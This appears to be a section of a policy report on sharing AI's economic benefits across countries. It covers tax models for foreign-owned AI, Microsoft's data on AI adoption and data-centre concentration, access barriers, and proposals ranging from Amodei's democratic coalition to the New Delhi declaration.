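Residents' income = wages + (1 − ζ) × income from capital and AI

Suppose a country produces 100, workers earn 60 of it, and foreigners own half of the capital. Residents then receive 60 + 20 = 80. AI triples output to 300, but wages fall to 10 per cent of it and foreigners come to own 90 per cent of the capital and AI. Residents now receive 30 + 27 = 57, which is 29 per cent less than before.

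Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among residents is the same whether the rest goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. For the world as a whole, ζ is zero as long as people own everything, because nobody is a foreigner. The model leaves out residents' income from investments abroad, which could protect a country with no AI industry of its own. Norway already has such investments through its oil fund, but poor countries have little money to invest.

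A government can also tax foreign-owned machines inside its borders. In the example, foreigners earn 243, so a 30 per cent tax would raise 73 and lift residents' income to 130. This works for robots and local data centres, but much less well if the AI runs on computers abroad, because the provider can book its profit there.

Nayebi therefore thinks countries that mainly import AI services should worry less about their headline tax rate than about whether they can find the profit to tax. One tool is a withholding tax, which the customer deducts from a payment abroad. A bank that pays a foreign AI company $10 million a year might have to send $1 million of it to its own government. If the AI company raised its price in response, the bank and its customers would bear part of the tax.

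Nayebi also calculates how productive AI would have to become to fund the same large public payment under different countries' tax rates. The required productivity ranges from 3.5 times today's level at Japan's rate of 29.7 per cent to 7.7 times at the United Arab Emirates' rate of 9 per cent, with Sweden at 4.4 times and Singapore at 5.0.

These figures illustrate the effect of a tax rate and are not forecasts for the countries. Governments rarely collect the full published rate, and the Emirati figure leaves out Abu Dhabi's large state investment funds. Nayebi uses US figures for everything else, including running costs and the share of tasks that machines can do, and assumes that the AI income arises where the government can tax it. The Emirati rate is far below the model's 27.5 per cent minimum, so this tax alone could never fund the payment.

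Even a country that reached its threshold might have little to give. The payment is 11 per cent of GDP, which comes to $12,000 for each American adult but only $110 a person in a country with a GDP of $1,000 a person.

### Where the users and the computers are

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in each period. Microsoft (2026) covers 2025, and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) adds the first quarter of 2026.

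| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |

The gap is growing, but use is rising in both groups. The North's rate was 1.75 times the South's in early 2025 and 1.79 times a year later, so the South has almost kept up proportionally. Differences between individual countries are much larger. Norway's rate had reached 46.4 per cent by the second half of 2025. Microsoft bases the estimates on data from its own products and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access, so they may be less accurate where most people go online by phone.

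Computing capacity is far more concentrated than AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that the United States and China host 86 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. They have about 21 per cent of its people, so they have roughly 23 times as much capacity per person as everyone else. The figure covers all data centres, and the split for AI chips alone may differ. Countries can use AI without hosting data centres, since a company in Kenya can rent a computer in Virginia. But their governments then have less to tax, and less control if the supplier cuts off the service.

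For many people, the first obstacle to benefiting from AI is the lack of an internet connection. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, report that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. One study they cite found that 47 per cent of people in the region's cities had access, compared with 12 per cent in the countryside.

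Price is another obstacle. In January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, and no leading developer adjusted its prices to local incomes. OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India later that year. "Everyone on Earth" would also have to include people in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Belarus and Venezuela, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. These countries together have about a fifth of the world's people.

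### What countries could share

Proposals for sharing AI's benefits across borders involve money, computing capacity, joint ownership or access to models. Access is the easiest to provide, since a developer can lower its prices in poor countries or publish a model's weights, and a government can subsidise subscriptions.

*Computing capacity* lets people build AI systems for their own languages, farms and clinics. Several states could pool their computers, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN, or donors could pay for time on commercial computers. But computers are of limited use without engineers, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022.

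*Money* is the most flexible, because people can spend it on food or school fees as well as on AI. It could come from companies, under something like the windfall clause, or from governments that tax AI profits and increase foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues also describe an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

Joint ownership could also give poorer countries some say. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that states develop advanced AI together under a treaty and divide the benefits fairly among the members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a looser organisation that would build or buy AI systems and supply them to neglected groups. The consortium would give its members more influence than the looser organisation would, but its benefits would go to participating states, leaving out people elsewhere.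 It would also have to screen its researchers for security, which could exclude many people from the countries it was meant to include.

### Why rich countries might share, and why they might not

Some supporters of these plans want fairness and faster development in poor countries. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Leading AI states may share for their own reasons, such as winning customers and allies or persuading other countries to accept safety rules.

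The safety motive could produce a bargain that both sides want. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that AI resources could attract countries not at the forefront of AI development into a treaty. Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s, set a precedent by offering help with civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

Whether the bargain works depends partly on what the leaders share. If a country that is behind in AI can spend 10 on a race that it has a 20 per cent chance of winning, with a prize worth 100, racing is worth 10 to it on average, and a payment of 15 would persuade it to stay out. If the leader instead shared technology that doubled the country's chances, racing would be worth 30. Dennis and colleagues cite research that also finds that sharing technology can make racing more attractive, which is a good reason to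 offer money or finished products rather than the means to build frontier models.

The country must also believe the offer. If it thinks the leader has an even chance of breaking its word, the promised 15 is worth only 7.5 and the country will race. The record on foreign aid is not encouraging, since only 5 of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

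International funding to share the benefits of AI has been very small so far. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced a $100 million programme for AI-driven development in Africa, or about 7 cents for each person on the continent.

The motives can also conflict. A subsidy that ties a country's hospitals to one American supplier helps American exports but makes the country less independent. The US government could later threaten to withdraw the service unless the country voted with it at the UN. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could enable this kind of coercion, and that wider access to powerful systems could help people who want to build weapons.

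### The conditions that governments set

Amodei wants democracies to share within a coalition. Members would freely trade chips and the machines that make them, while working together to deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and help one another through employment crises. If they recognised one another's drug trials, for example, new medicines could reach all of them sooner. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies, admit other countries that met its standards and ideally grow to include the whole world. Amodei also hopes coordination would benefit developing countries.

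Amodei argues for excluding adversaries because of the power AI could give them. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like a medieval army facing the US Marines of the Second World War, and that AI could make dictatorships permanent. If he is right, selling chips to a dictatorship could harm its own people as well as its neighbours. But those people cannot choose to meet the coalition's standards. The coalition could deny their government chips and still sell them medicines such as cancer drugs, though Amodei does not explain whether it would.

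The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely ignores the nuclear age's lessons about institutions. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps its members use nuclear technology peacefully. Amodei has since partly moved towards this view. In his September essay he asked democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible, while warning that compliance would be hard to verify. In his November essay he welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. But he would cooperate with China only on safety and would still deny it chips.

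China's stated policy sounds more inclusive. Dennis and colleagues report that its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative makes "shared benefits" one of three fundamental principles and promises poorer countries help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products. They add that China's leaders put national sovereignty and political stability first, so the offer comes without Amodei's condition about repression. Both powers have a strategic interest in supplying other countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that the two powers' rivalry significantly influences how the benefits spread. A country that can buy from either has some bargaining power, which it would lose if joining one side meant giving up supplies from the other.

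The two rivals did sign the same text in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi states that AI's promise is best realised only when "its benefits are shared by humanity". It calls robust digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity prerequisites for using AI. The official list of supporters has 87 countries (including Russia and Iran), the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations.

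However, the signatories only "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources but is "voluntary and non-binding". The declaration is evidence that governments accept the principle, but it sets no budget, deadline or amount of computing power for acting on it.

The UN has given poorer countries more of a voice. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Member states also agreed that year to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggest could host negotiations on sharing the benefits. Like the New Delhi charter, the resolution does not oblige anyone to pay. More than a year after it was adopted, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warned that current trends could exclude billions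 of people from meaningful access.

### Whether cheap exports are enough

Formal sharing might be unnecessary if companies export good, cheap AI. Software crosses borders easily, and by early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times. Open-weight models suit importing countries particularly well because local companies can keep and adapt them. India's government has made applications based on open models a core part of its AI plans.

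Better products can also bring in many more users. AI use grew most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft links Japan's rise to AI's improvement in languages other than English. A good free model in the right language may help a student or a small shop more than a share in a distant data centre would.

But a country can have plenty of AI and still depend on others for it. Even with open models, it may need foreign chips and foreign developers' next releases, and closed models leave it more exposed. A country can reduce this risk by using several suppliers and keeping enough computers at home to run its hospitals and tax office. For most countries, that is more realistic than building a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues consider basic digital infrastructure one of the safest things for donors to fund now.

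Cheap AI may also replace the work that poorer countries sell to richer ones. A country where a million people each earn $5,000 a year answering calls for foreign companies would lose $5 billion a year if AI took over the calls. Fifty million of its people would each have to gain $100 a year from cheap AI to make up for that, and the gains might not go to the people who lost their jobs.

The foreign companies and their customers would keep most of the savings. If they were in the same country as the workers, one government could tax the savings and compensate the workers. But the workers' government cannot tax most of these companies and customers, and the government that can does not need the workers' votes. Exports can therefore fulfil a promise of worldwide access without compensating these workers, which would require money from abroad or assets that their country already owned.
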